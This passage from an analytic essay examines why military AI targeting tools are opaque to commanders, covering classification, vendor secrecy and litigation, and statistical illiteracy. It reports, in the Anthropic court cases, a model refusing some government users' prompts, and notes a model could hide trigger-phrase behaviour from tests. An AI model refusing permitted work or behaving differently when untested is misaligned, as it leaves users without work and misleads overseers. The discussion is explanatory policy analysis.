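The obvious remedy for the joint commander is admission to LANTERN, which restores source knowledge of the inputs by letting the commander read the transcript itself. But admission takes time, someone must first realise that the commander needs it, and each extra reader slightly raises the risk of a leak. The coalition commander's admission depends on a foreign government, and the target may move before that government decides.

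Some of these barriers are unnecessary. According to an Air Force notice from August 2026, error rates were high and over-classification was frequent in a system where hundreds of officials can make original classification decisions. In October, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI tools to manage classification. According to a memo, existing procedures were "trapping vital data in stovepipes". Wallin told DefenseScoop that over-classification can keep information from coalition partners who need it and that automation could reduce such mistakes, but warned that an AI system might also misclassify information faster. If the trial succeeds, the system is to become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. A commander who wanted to know why a document was classified might then have to question a second AI system.

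Analysts can describe a source that must stay secret without identifying it. US Intelligence Community Directive 206, which sets sourcing rules for the agencies' analytic reports, requires analysts to cite their sources and describe whatever affects a source's quality and credibility, such as the age of the information, the source's access to it, and possible bias or deception. For the warehouse, the description might read: "Intercepted conversation, nine days old, between two people with access to the port. Neither mentioned missiles. Deception is possible." This covers most of what the joint commander would have asked without revealing which telephone was intercepted or how. However, the commander has to trust whoever wrote the description, and a more useful description may reveal more about the source.

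The directive concerns reports that analysts write. For a target list, the software would have to carry the description from the original document through every step to the screen, and the interface designer would have to leave room for it. The Senate bill would take a small step in this direction by having the intelligence agencies' AI chiefs examine whether to identify information that an AI system has generated or substantially changed, and how to preserve that information as it moves through the intelligence process.

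Sanitised summaries go further and remove the source from the text. One common form is the tear line, a line on a report below which the agency prints a version for readers with less access. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence proposes tear lines and separable summaries for sharing warnings about foreign threats with AI companies, and the same method could also work for the coalition commander. In the summary, the agency could tell the commander that intelligence other than imagery points to military storage at the warehouse, which would be much more useful than a score alone.

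Sanitising can also hide that two reports share a source. Suppose the ally's secret agent at the port is one of the two men on the telephone. The Americans send a summary that mentions "a source with access", and the ally sends its own. Each headquarters believes it has independent confirmation, but both reports come from the same man. Somebody with access to both files has to check for this before the summaries go out.

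None of these measures helps much with training data. For that, the military needs evaluators who are cleared to see both the data and the model. They could examine the detector's training data, test the detector on buildings the engineers had left out of training, and question a language model to see whether it gives LANTERN material to users who should not have it. If they had versions of a model trained with and without the LANTERN transcripts, they could measure how much the transcripts changed its answers. This would show the commander how much the answers depended on the compartment as a whole, though it would not trace any label to a particular document.

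American law already provides for some of this work. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models and to write department-wide standards for performance and testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Another provision requires testing standards and secure places to evaluate publicly available models that the intelligence agencies host in classified settings, according to ETO AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*.

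Evaluators with clearances are usually the government's own employees or contractors. Outsiders would be more independent, but Marijan expects militaries to audit their systems internally and doubts that outsiders will be able to. They face what the legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box", a secretive state using a system that is hard to understand. In the OpenAI contract that The Intercept obtained, the government had blacked out the entire section on "System Oversight", so readers can't tell who checks what.

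The evaluators must then convey their findings to people who are not cleared to see the evidence. They could do this by describing the training data at several levels of classification. A version for every user might read: "Satellite and drone images of military depots, mostly inland and mostly in summer, up to June 2025." A secret version could add the number of port buildings and the sensors that took the pictures, and a LANTERN version could name the collections themselves. The joint commander needs only the version for every user to notice that the detector was not trained for a port in winter.

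Even that sentence would help an enemy, who could read it as advice to store missiles in ports in winter. Marijan warns that revealing too much about a system can help people interfere with it. The broad description may therefore have to be secret too, but there is little reason to put it in a compartment that the detector's users cannot access. The Senate bill would require the director of national intelligence to report whether and how users learn about the limits of AI tools that support lethal targeting, including the date a tool's training data ends, the databases it can reach, and the tasks it is trained or approved for. The bill would not require any improvement in current practice, and Congress would still have to pass it.

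### The objection that commanders have always relied on hidden sources

A classified training set can be seen as another hidden source, like the spies and code-breakers whose intelligence generals used long before machine learning. Generals could not question these sources, so they judged the intelligence by the agency's record, how well it fitted with other evidence, and whatever hints the intelligence officer was willing to give.

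The objection is largely right about inputs. A LANTERN transcript raises much the same problem whether it reaches the warehouse file through a language model or in an envelope, and the old remedies of source descriptions and tear lines work about as well as before.

Training on classified sources makes mistakes harder to correct. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American agencies relied heavily on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, for the false claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. German intelligence handled the defector, and the American analysts who used his reports could not question him. Hidden sources were therefore already dangerous without AI, but investigators could trace the claim to one man, and the CIA eventually withdrew his reports. If engineers had trained a model on those reports, deleting the files would have left the weights unchanged. They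 would have had to retrain the model or correct it another way, and then show that the correction had worked.

Training can also make evidence look independent when it is not. Suppose a language model was trained on two years of LANTERN transcripts, in which the listening service's analysts usually took "long crates" to mean missiles. Given the new call, the model assesses it as consistent with a missile store. The model learned this interpretation from the analysts, so if they were wrong about the crates before, it will probably repeat their error. A joint commander who knows about the call but not the training data would count the analysts' reading and the model's as two separate opinions.

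Training a model on secret reports differs from a human analyst's experience partly in degree, as a defender of the plan could point out. An officer who has read such reports for twenty years also has hunches and cannot say which report produced them. But colleagues can question the officer, who will remember at least the more important sources and has read only the compartments he or she could access. One analyst's mistake also stays fairly local, while a model at the centre of a system as widely used as Maven could repeat the same mistake to every user. A model has the advantage that evaluators can put the same thousand questions to it before anyone relies on it, but this helps only if they are allowed to see the data.

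### Who lacks which kind of understanding

Classification mainly deprives commanders of source knowledge and design knowledge. The joint commander outside LANTERN lacks source knowledge about the call, and the coalition commander may lack it about nearly everything used to produce the label. The commander on every list has source knowledge about the inputs, but not about what the model learned in training.

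If the training data is classified, everyone outside its compartment, including many of the engineers who built the model, lacks part of the design knowledge. With full access to the compartment, the third commander may see the training set and the test results, but will still depend on evaluators to work out what they mean for using the model at a port in winter.

Classification reduces the other three kinds of transparency less. People can learn the detector's general rule and study its code without the transcript, so classification removes functional and structural transparency only when the state also restricts the model itself, for instance because its weights may contain secrets. In that case, outside researchers and company engineers without clearances lose both. Run transparency is at risk because a full log of what happened at nine o'clock contains the classified inputs. If half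 the drone frames failed to arrive, the company technician best able to find the fault may not have permission to open the log.

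## Proprietary models and vendor secrecy

Vendor secrecy can keep information from everyone in the military, even a general with every clearance, so a commander may have no colleague to ask. Classification prevents a company technician without a clearance from opening the military's logs, but at least a few people in the armed forces have usually read them.

### What a vendor can withhold

Suppose one company trained the detector that scored the warehouse, and another runs the platform that displays the target list. Between them, the companies can withhold the model's weights, the training data, the test results, hidden instructions, notice of updates, and the definitions of the categories the platform uses to classify what is on the battlefield.

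If the company keeps the weights, the military can only send the detector pictures and read the scores. An analyst could still run useful experiments, such as painting the fence out of the photograph to see whether the 0.91 score falls. But the military's specialists cannot examine the model's internals, and they depend on the company to keep old versions. If the company deletes the version that scored the warehouse before investigators ask about the strike, nobody can repeat the calculation.

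Without a description of the training data, the commander cannot find out whether the detector's training images included any ports in winter. The company may have bought the images under a licence that forbids sharing them, or it may believe the collection is what its rivals would most like to copy.

Test results can mislead if the company releases only the overall accuracy. Suppose it tested the detector on 1,000 buildings and reports that 93 per cent of the labels were correct. The detector correctly labelled 873 of 900 inland depots in summer, but only 61 of 100 port buildings in winter. The overall figure is accurate, but the commander at the port needs the figure for port buildings in winter, which is 61 per cent.

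Hidden instructions can affect the summary that a language model writes beside the score. Developers and platform operators usually place text, called a system prompt, before the user's input. One line of it might instruct the model to give only the most likely reading. The commander would then read "probable missile store", when without that line the model might have written "missile store or furniture depot".

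An update can change how reliable a given score is. For example, nine in ten buildings that the old version scored around 0.91 might have held missiles, while only seven in ten that the new version scores around 0.91 might hold them. A commander who learned to trust such scores before the update would trust them too much afterward, and would have no reason to suspect this unless someone announced the change.

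A platform's categories are the easiest part to overlook. Its ontology is a list of the kinds of thing that can exist on the battlefield, the properties each kind may have and the links between them. Suppose the list includes "missile store", "fuel store" and "other military building" but has no entry for a commercial warehouse in which an army rents one corner. An analyst who suspects this has to pick one of the existing labels, and the commander never learns that a better one was missing. The ontology also contains rules for deciding when two reports concern the same object. A bad rule could add evidence about a neighbouring grain store to the warehouse's record. Customers often write much of an ontology themselves with the vendor's tools, so the vendor may own only the format and the standard categories that came with the product.

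The contractor may also lack information about the model. A platform company such as Palantir, which ran Anthropic's language model inside Maven, can pass on only what its supplier has told it and allows it to share.

### How the law protects these secrets

American federal law treats information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights, training sets and unpublished test results can all qualify. A company keeps this protection if it shows them to a customer under a confidentiality agreement, but loses it if it publishes them. Federal employees also commit a crime if they disclose, without legal authority, trade secrets they learned through their work. A Pentagon evaluator who has seen a company's detector perform poorly at ports may therefore be unable to give the figures to an allied commander,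 even if none of them are classified.

Defence procurement rules add a second layer. For products that companies develop specially for the military, the government's rights depend mainly on who paid:

- If the government paid for all the development, it normally gets unlimited rights and can show the material to anyone.
- If both sides paid, it can use the material for government purposes, which includes giving it to another contractor working for the government.
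- If the company paid, the government gets much narrower rights, and can usually not show the material to a competitor.

The government can have the right to use something without possessing it, so the contract must also require the company to deliver it. An older brochure, the Department of Defense's *Understanding and Leveraging Data Rights in DoD Acquisitions*, warns that "mere access" may not be enough. When officials are unsure what they will need, it recommends a priced option, which sets in the contract what the government would pay to get the data later.

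*When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Trope, 2026) recounts a 2006 report by Congress's auditors, which found that the Army and Air Force had not acquired the technical data rights they needed for weapons including the C-17 transport and the F-22 fighter. This limited their freedom to change how they maintained the equipment, and could leave the original manufacturer as the only company able to do the work. With a learned model, the military could similarly come to depend on the manufacturer to explain and correct its product.

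The Pentagon normally buys commercial software under the licence that the seller offers to everyone, unless that licence conflicts with federal law or fails to meet the military's needs. This makes sense for a word processor, because the government did not pay to develop it and the company has little reason to hand over its source code for the price of a few licences. A language model that a company also sells to the public can qualify as commercial too, even with minor modifications for military users. Its standard licence may place many restrictions on the customer while requiring the seller to disclose very little. Officials can negotiate for more disclosure, but they usually have to pay for it.

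The regulations changed in 2026. SOF AT&L's *Intellectual Property from the Government Perspective* (2026), a set of slides prepared in February by the lawyers who advise America's special operations forces on acquisition, directs readers to the overhauled federal and Pentagon rules on patents and data. Officials cannot repeal the test of who paid for technical data by rewriting regulations, because the test rests on a statute. Existing contracts generally keep the clauses that the parties signed, so the rights over a detector bought in 2024 may differ from those over one bought in 2026.

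Some AI purchases avoid the standard clauses because the Pentagon can buy prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, in which the parties negotiate nearly all the terms. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement, worth up to $200 million, was one of these. A new Pentagon manual covers the acquisition of technical data under both standard contracts and other transaction agreements, according to Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data*.

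The Pentagon also issued guidance on intellectual property in AI programmes in August 2025. Trope explains that the guidance is meant to secure the rights to maintain, repair and upgrade a system throughout its life, with or without the original company. By January 2026, however, the Pentagon's main demand was for broad permission to use the models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials that month to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. That clause covers what the military may do with a model, but a commander with this permission still would not know how the detector performs at ports.

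### The Army's memo on its command network

An Army memo from September 2025 is a useful test of what vendor secrecy covers, because its author complained of being unable to verify a vendor's software. The Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme (NGC2) connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through shared data. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, had won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies.

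In a memo on 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote that the Army should treat it as "very high risk" and that "we cannot verify that the software itself is secure". According to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, Chiulli found that any authorised user could reach all the applications and data regardless of clearance, and that no log recorded what users did. The platform also hosted outside applications that had not gone through the Army's security assessment. One had 25 serious weaknesses in its code, and three more each had over 200 that the Army still needed to assess.

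Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that the company had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Its statement is consistent with the vulnerability counts for outside applications but does not address the complaint about access and logs. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army rank and fix weaknesses.

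The Army kept the companies on after ten months of exercises with two divisions. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) announced in June that Anduril would lead the programme's common data layer, with Palantir and a smaller company, Raft. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* reports that the order falls under a ten-year agreement, capped at $20 billion, that also covers other Anduril products. The decision suggests that the Army was satisfied with the repairs, or at least with their progress, but the Army has not published a second assessment to compare with the first.

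In the memo, Chiulli was asking who could get into the system and what an intruder could do there, not how any model reached its conclusions. These security questions are separate from whether anyone understands the models, since a perfectly secure network can run a detector that nobody understands. Reuters also did not report that the companies had refused to show the Army anything. The memo is therefore poor evidence of vendor secrecy, though it does show that soldiers can be using a prototype before the Army knows what is in it.

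One finding still concerns opacity. Without a log, investigators could not establish who had opened the warehouse file or changed its label before the commander saw it. They would lack run transparency even if they fully understood the detector.

The June contract may matter more for opacity than the memo does. Raft is to supply registries of the available data, as well as tools that convert data between formats. Conversion can shift definitions, for example if "storage building, use unknown" in one system becomes "military storage" in another. The Army did not announce who would own the definitions.

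### Who can see and change a deployed model

The best public evidence on this comes from the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. When Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, the department declared it a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged both decisions, and the two sides had to tell the courts what a vendor can do to a model the military is already using.

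The department's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. The department, he wrote, would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He later added that Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad. The company had reportedly raised concerns about the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

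Anthropic answered that it had no "kill switch" and could not see or control its models after the Pentagon deployed them, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April. Its head of public-sector business said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot read the prompts that military users send. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. Before each installation, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the model with prompts that imitate its real work. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these tests. A monitor in the military version scores prompts for risk, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

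On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled mostly for Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the government no longer relied on the claim of a back door and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that the department could not trust the company. Lin found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and did not meet the legal definition, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She added that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

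Anthropic supplied most of this technical evidence, and no independent inspector confirmed it in court. But the government had the systems, a strong motive to contradict the company and months to do so. It had also begun an audit for malicious changes and did not claim to have found any. The account is therefore probably right about the models then in use. It is weaker evidence that the department's tests would find every hidden fault, because Lin noted only that the government had offered nothing to show otherwise. A model could behave normally in thousands of tests but differently when given one rare phrase.

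The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the second law on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion. The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function, and the majority held that no bad motive is necessary. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude through training, and the judges noted that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. In one case, which Lin's order also describes, the ordinary commercial version refused some of the federal public-health agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

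The majority did not need to find that a kill switch existed. Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each new version of its models, and the department cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber", as the court put it. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas took seriously the prospect that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

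Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In Bot Mutiny's account, she interpreted "manipulate" from the verbs around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate subversion and deceit. On that reading, the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. According to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Henderson found that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not address the free-speech question. The majority did address it, and held that the department had acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's advocacy.

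On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's records point to a different kind of threat. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it. On the other side, Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

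The two courts disagreed more about the law than about the technology, and they were partly considering different periods. Lin's findings mainly concern the copy already on the military's computers, which stays fixed and which the military can test for as long as it likes. The appeals court also considered the next copy. What the department has learned about one version may not hold for the next, so it has to rebuild much of its knowledge of the design with each release. A military that keeps the old version avoids this but falls behind, as the majority pointed out in its remark about amber.

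The evidence also shows that secrecy keeps information from both the vendor and the military. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks or how the answers turn out, so it cannot tell if Claude is misreading port warehouses. The department can see the answers, but it cannot get the training data through testing alone. If Claude helped to write the entry for the warehouse, neither side would have all the information needed to explain a mistake.

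Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" during the hearing in May. Axios pointed out that this is true of AI models in general. Company secrecy explains only part of this opacity. Anthropic's own engineers cannot fully explain Claude's answers either, and replacing the vendor would not solve that problem.

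### The vendors' case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Training a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and anyone with a copy of the weights has most of the product. A rival who learned how the company chose and cleaned its data could save years of work. Some of the data may belong to other people, who licensed it on condition that the company not share it.

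Some of this secrecy also benefits the military, because it protects the commander much as classification does. An enemy with the detector's weights could test thousands of camouflage patterns on a computer until one made the detector label a missile store as a furniture depot. An enemy who had read the system prompt would know which kinds of evidence the model was instructed to ignore.

Companies can also decline to sell. The Pentagon has spent years trying to attract technology firms that do little defence work, and demanding their source code and training data might drive them away, though how many would leave is uncertain. In 2019, after Google had stopped seeking work on Project Maven, the head of the Pentagon's innovation unit said its latest AI tender had drawn 60 applicants, according to Trope. Those companies were willing to work for the military, but nobody had asked them to disclose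 their code or data.

These reasons justify keeping secrets from competitors and enemies. They are much weaker grounds for keeping secrets from a handful of the customer's own evaluators, who can sign confidentiality agreements and work on the company's premises. They also hardly apply to disclosing that the detector performs badly at ports in winter. A company might prefer to hide that weakness to protect sales, but no competitor could build a detector from knowing about it.

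### What each remedy reveals

The cheapest remedy is a contract clause requiring disclosure. It could require the vendor to describe the training data, break down test results by place and season, provide the system prompt, and give advance notice of every change. For the warehouse, this would produce the figure of 61 per cent. The military has the most bargaining power before it signs, when the vendor still wants the sale, so officials need to know by then what a commander will later ask. A clause does not verify the vendor's statements or reveal anything the vendor never measured. The main contractor also has to put the same duties into its contracts with its suppliers, or the clause will bind only the platform company.

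Audits under confidentiality can check those statements. The auditors might only be able to query the model, which is roughly what the department did in its own tests of Claude. They might also see the weights, the training records and unreported failed tests. With this access, they could search the training pictures for ports and find that the few examples all came from one harbour in July. Everyone else still can't see the evidence. The commander receives a conclusion and has to trust the auditors, so it matters who pays them and whether the vendor can veto their report. An audit also goes out of date quickly. Anduril called the Army's memo outdated within about a month, and whether or not that was fair, the next version of a model needs a new audit.

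Vendors sometimes deposit source code with a neutral third party, an arrangement called escrow, so that customers can keep using the software if the vendor goes bankrupt. They could also deposit a model's weights. Nobody sees the deposit unless a condition for its release is met. If the contract allows release after a suspected unlawful attack, investigators could recover the exact version that produced the 0.91 score, even if the vendor had since replaced it. To run it, they would also need other components, including the code that prepares the pictures, the settings and the system prompt. Officials should have someone rebuild a working system from the deposit before they rely on it. Even a complete deposit would not show why the model gave that score, and it would not include training data unless the contract required it.

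With a government-owned ontology, the military writes and owns the category definitions, so any officer with access can look up what "missile store" covers and how it differs from "military storage". Staff can add "commercial building, part military use" without asking a company, and can take the definitions with them to another platform. The ally's commander could use the same list, which would prevent some of the misunderstandings between the two headquarters. But even if the label is clearly defined, the detector may still apply it to every long building with a fence. The military also needs people to maintain the list, because an out-of-date official category can be as misleading as a vendor's.

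Open-weight models give the military the most direct access, because their developers publish the weights. The military can run a copy on its own computers, test it without the vendor's knowledge, examine its internals and keep it unchanged for as long as necessary. However, many developers release only a general description of the training data. If a contractor trains the model further for military use, the new weights may be secret. Enemies can also download the original model and test their camouflage against it. Even experts struggle to interpret a complete set of weights. With open weights, the department would have known that no vendor could switch off its copy, but it still could not have predicted how the model would behave in every operation.

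Using several vendors at once lets the military compare their systems' results. Eight companies agreed in May 2026 to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks, which makes this easier. If a second company's detector examined the same picture of the warehouse and gave a score of 0.3, that would be a good reason to send another drone.

Agreement between two detectors is harder to interpret, because they may share mistakes. In the earlier example of a port with one missile store among 400 buildings, a detector wrongly flags one harmless building in a hundred, or about four in all. If two such detectors make their mistakes independently, the chance that both will flag any given harmless building is one in 10,000, and a building on both lists is almost certainly the right one. But if half of the mistakes are shared, perhaps because both companies bought training pictures from the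 same supplier, the detectors will agree on about two harmless buildings as well as the real one. A building on both lists then holds missiles only about one time in three, compared with one in five for a single detector. The military can't tell which case applies without knowing something about the training data, which the vendors are withholding.

A choice of vendors also gives the Pentagon bargaining power, though it has not always used this to learn more about their models. When Hegseth was pressing Anthropic for wider permission to use Claude in February, he told the company that the department "had many other vendors to choose from", according to an Anthropic executive's account that the government did not dispute. The department could have used the same pressure to get test results and notice of changes.

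Disclosure clauses and confidential audits would help the commander at the port most, because together they provide the relevant facts and some reason to believe them. Escrow is most useful after something has gone wrong. Open weights and multiple vendors mostly reduce the military's dependence on a single company, which is a separate problem from ignorance, though the two often occur together.

### The understanding that vendor secrecy denies

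Vendor secrecy restricts design knowledge more than any other kind, because the vendor can withhold it from the commander, the evaluators and the government's most senior officials. The department's tests of Claude show that a military can rebuild part of this knowledge itself, but the work takes resources and must be repeated for each version.

If the vendor withholds the weights and code, the military's specialists also lose the structural transparency they would need to repair faults themselves. They lose only some functional transparency, because analysts can still vary the inputs and work out part of the rule the system follows. For a large learned model, the vendor may not know the rest of the rule either.

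Run transparency depends on where the model runs. The military can keep the logs if the model runs on its own computers, provided someone has built the logging that Chiulli found missing. When the model runs on a vendor's computers, the company may hold the only record of what happened in a particular run.

Vendor secrecy usually does not prevent a commander from knowing the sources behind an assessment, because the photographs and the intercept belong to the state. The exception is material that comes through the vendor. A company that sells finished assessments based on commercial satellite pictures may refuse to reveal which pictures it used, and a platform may merge several reports into one entry without showing how. Even a commander with every clearance could then be unaware that the newest picture of the warehouse was eleven days old.

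## Users' lack of technical training

Suppose the state grants the commander at the port access to LANTERN, and the vendor hands over its full test report. The commander reads that the detector had a precision of 0.99 on a balanced test set. This is true, and a tester would understand it at once. A commander who does not know the terms will probably think it means that 99 of every 100 buildings the detector picks out at this port hold missiles, when the right figure may be nearer 20.

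Lack of training makes a system opaque to a user who can get the relevant information but cannot understand it, although someone with the right skills could. If the user cannot get the information, the cause is secrecy, and if nobody could understand it, however skilled, the cause is the model's complexity. Burrell's "technical illiteracy" mainly concerns code, but the definition here also covers test results, which officers need to read more often.

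A system that is neither secret nor complicated can still be opaque to a user without technical training. For example, a headquarters might plan its supply convoys with a tool whose 300 rules army programmers wrote by hand. The tool is unclassified, and the army owns the code. One rule rejects any road with a bridge that cannot carry 10% more than the weight of the heaviest lorry. The heaviest lorry weighs 38 tonnes, so a bridge must be able to carry 41.8 tonnes. The bridge on the coast road can carry only 40, so the tool sends every convoy inland. A logistics officer who has never programmed can open the file but cannot find the rule, which is one line of code full of abbreviations. A colleague with a few weeks of programming experience finds it in minutes and explains it in a sentence. The officer can then judge whether the safety margin is worth the detour.

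*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes systems of this kind as generally transparent, and the convoy tool is transparent to the colleague. The officer had difficulty partly because of how the information was presented. If the programmers had printed the rules in plain English, the officer would have needed no training. A military can therefore either train users or rewrite what they have to read.

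Wood and Rebera also think "illiteracy" is too narrow a term for users' limits. Some people have the skills to understand a model but cannot do so in practice because it has too many weights and connections to examine. Developers may also retrain the model within weeks or months, replacing it before anyone has finished reviewing it. Wood and Rebera are right that skill is not enough, since even a commander with a statistics degree cannot read sixty pages in four minutes.

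Lack of training, lack of time and model size need different remedies, since training does not give users more time. A shortage of time counts as a lack of training only where skill would save time, as when a trained reader turns straight to the relevant results, such as those for port buildings. Even a skilled reader with a month to spare could not work through a large model, so its size is better treated as part of its complexity.

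### Four levels of skill

"Technical training" covers skills that take anything from an afternoon to several years to learn. The most basic is reading a score or an error rate, which requires knowing which buildings a percentage was calculated from and how it might change for a different set. Another is knowing typical failures, for example that detectors tend to do worse in places and seasons missing from their training data, or that language models can write fluent sentences about things that never happened. A third is reading documentation, such as finding the results for winter ports in a long report and noticing if the testers never tried any. Reading code takes the longest to learn, and it shows only part of how a learned model works, because what the model learned about missile stores, for example, is in the weights.

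During a briefing, a commander at the port could use the two simplest skills, knowing typical failures and reading error rates. The first would lead the commander to ask whether anyone had tested the detector on ports in winter, and the second would help the commander understand the answer, that it was right 61 times out of 100. A staff officer can read the vendor's report before the operation starts. Engineers could read the code to investigate a fault, such as a line that replaces missing drone frames with the previous picture, but no commander will read it between the briefing and the strike.

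### What a score of 0.91 means when missile stores are rare

Even with a well-tested detector, a score of 0.91 means a 91 per cent chance that a building holds missiles only if missile stores are as common among the buildings scanned as they were in the test.

Suppose the vendor tested the detector on 2,000 buildings, half of which held missiles. This even split is what "balanced" meant on page 31. A hundred of the buildings scored about 0.91, and 91 of that hundred held missiles. Engineers would call this score well calibrated because, in this test set, it matches the proportion of those hundred buildings that held missiles. About 9 in every 100 buildings with missiles got this score, as did about 9 in every 1,000 without them.

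At the port, only one building in 400 stores missiles. A hundred such ports would have 100 missile stores and 39,900 other buildings. If the detector performed as it did in the test, about 9 of the missile stores and about 359 of the other buildings would score around 0.91. Only 9 of those 368 buildings, or roughly one in forty, would hold missiles. The detector would be as good as it was in the test, but ports have so many furniture depots and grain stores that even the small share scoring around 0.91 would outnumber the missile stores.

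If the drone instead followed a tip that is right half the time, the odds would match those in the vendor's test, and a score of 0.91 would mean about a 91 per cent chance of a missile store. Both figures are lower than the earlier one in five and 99 per cent because those counted all high scores together, and most real missile stores score above 0.91. Even in the best case, the commander cannot tell from the score how many missile stores the detector misses, or whether the missiles have left since the drone filmed the building.

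Summary measures of accuracy have the same weakness. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph from the US Army War College, suggests that staffs could use the F1 score to judge how well a system picks out unusual activity. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of real cases that raise an alarm:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

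In the vendor's test, the detector gave high scores to all 1,000 missile stores and 10 of the other buildings, so precision was 0.99, recall was 1 and F1 was 0.995. In a port with one missile store, the detector finds it and raises about four false alarms. Precision drops to 0.2 and F1 to 0.33, although the detector's error rates have not changed. The vendor's F1 score would mislead an officer who has learned only that a high score is good. Officers would benefit more from learning to ask how many of the test buildings held missiles.

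### Whether knowing about AI improves reliance on it

An officer who can do this arithmetic may still follow a wrong label under pressure. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people's knowledge of AI affects their reliance on it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether the aircraft in each of ten pictures was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and the person could change the answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. They also scored each person's "AI background" from quiz questions, experience with AI and programming, and how much the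 person had heard about AI.

People with the least AI background switched their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

The curve is only weak evidence that a short course could do harm. It shows how often people switched their answers, and since much of the advice was right, people who switched less did not necessarily make fewer mistakes. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so the upper end of the curve is based on few people. The researchers also gave nobody any training, so those who knew more about AI may have differed in other ways. On mistakes, the researchers found that among people who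 had done poorly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected an error, instead of spoiling a right answer, rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with future officers. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for age, sex and other differences.

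Cadets were hardly better than the public at accepting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues count 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the public's as rejections of correct advice. These figures may be too high. The totals behind them are close to the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice, so they probably include rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

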